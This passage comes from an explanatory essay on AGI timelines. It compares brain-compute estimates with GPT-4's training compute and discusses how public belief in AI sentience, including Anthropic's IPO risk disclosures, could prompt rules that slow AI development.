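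Forecasters now give these estimates less weight, and many instead extrapolate from what AI systems can already do. One reason is that computers now exceed the lower estimates. A single Nvidia H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision AI developers commonly use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, or about 20 times the figure for the first 30 years of a human brain's life. GPT-4 was not an AGI, so either the estimate of the brain's computing is too low, or the brain learns more efficiently, or evolution gave it a better start.

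The estimates are still useful evidence against the claim that AGI needs computers far more powerful than any that exist. But they assume that a brain's useful work consists mainly of signals between neurons. If Seth or Cao is right that metabolism is an essential part of that work, the true figure could be much higher.

### Beliefs about sentience and what they could change

Research on consciousness could affect the prospects for AGI even if intelligence does not depend on consciousness. If enough people come to believe that AI systems can suffer, companies and governments may restrict how developers train, copy, test or delete them. These restrictions could make AGI slower or more expensive to build, whether or not the belief is true.

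Anthropic listed the possible sentience of AI among its risk factors for investors, according to an MIT Technology Review article on the company's move to go public, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The company was concerned that its approach to the subject might lead it to adopt more rules than its competitors to ensure that its models are treated well. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* describes its research programme on the question.

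The warning was a small part of a long list of risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that risk factors fill more than 90 pages of the prospectus, about a third of it. Mills highlights catastrophic risks to humanity, models that are becoming harder to monitor, and very large spending commitments for computing, but does not mention sentience. Companies also have legal reasons to disclose remote risks, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects to slow down.

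Rules that only one company adopts would probably have little effect on when AGI arrives, because its competitors could carry on. A law that applied to all companies would have more effect. JD Supra's *When Science Fiction Becomes Enterprise Risk*, a legal commentary, suggests that if people began to see AI as having moral standing, the pressure on companies could resemble that of Europe's data-protection law and put trillions of dollars of AI assets at risk. If such a law would delay AGI by two years, a 10% chance of it would make the average expected arrival date about ten weeks later.

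If integrated information theory became widely accepted, the case for restrictions would weaken, because the theory implies that conventional computers have almost no consciousness, however they behave. Wider acceptance of workspace theory might strengthen the case, since Gurnee and colleagues have already found something like a workspace in Claude.

Public opinion about AI consciousness may not follow the neuroscience. Newsroom America cites a recent poll in which 33% of Americans thought AI would definitely or probably become conscious eventually, and another 7% thought it already had. It also reports that Ben Gross, a doctoral student, asked why people attribute consciousness to models that chat but not to models that recognise faces or drive cars. The likely reason is that chatbots use language. If so, a more fluent or affectionate chatbot could affect public opinion more than the next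 Cogitate experiment.
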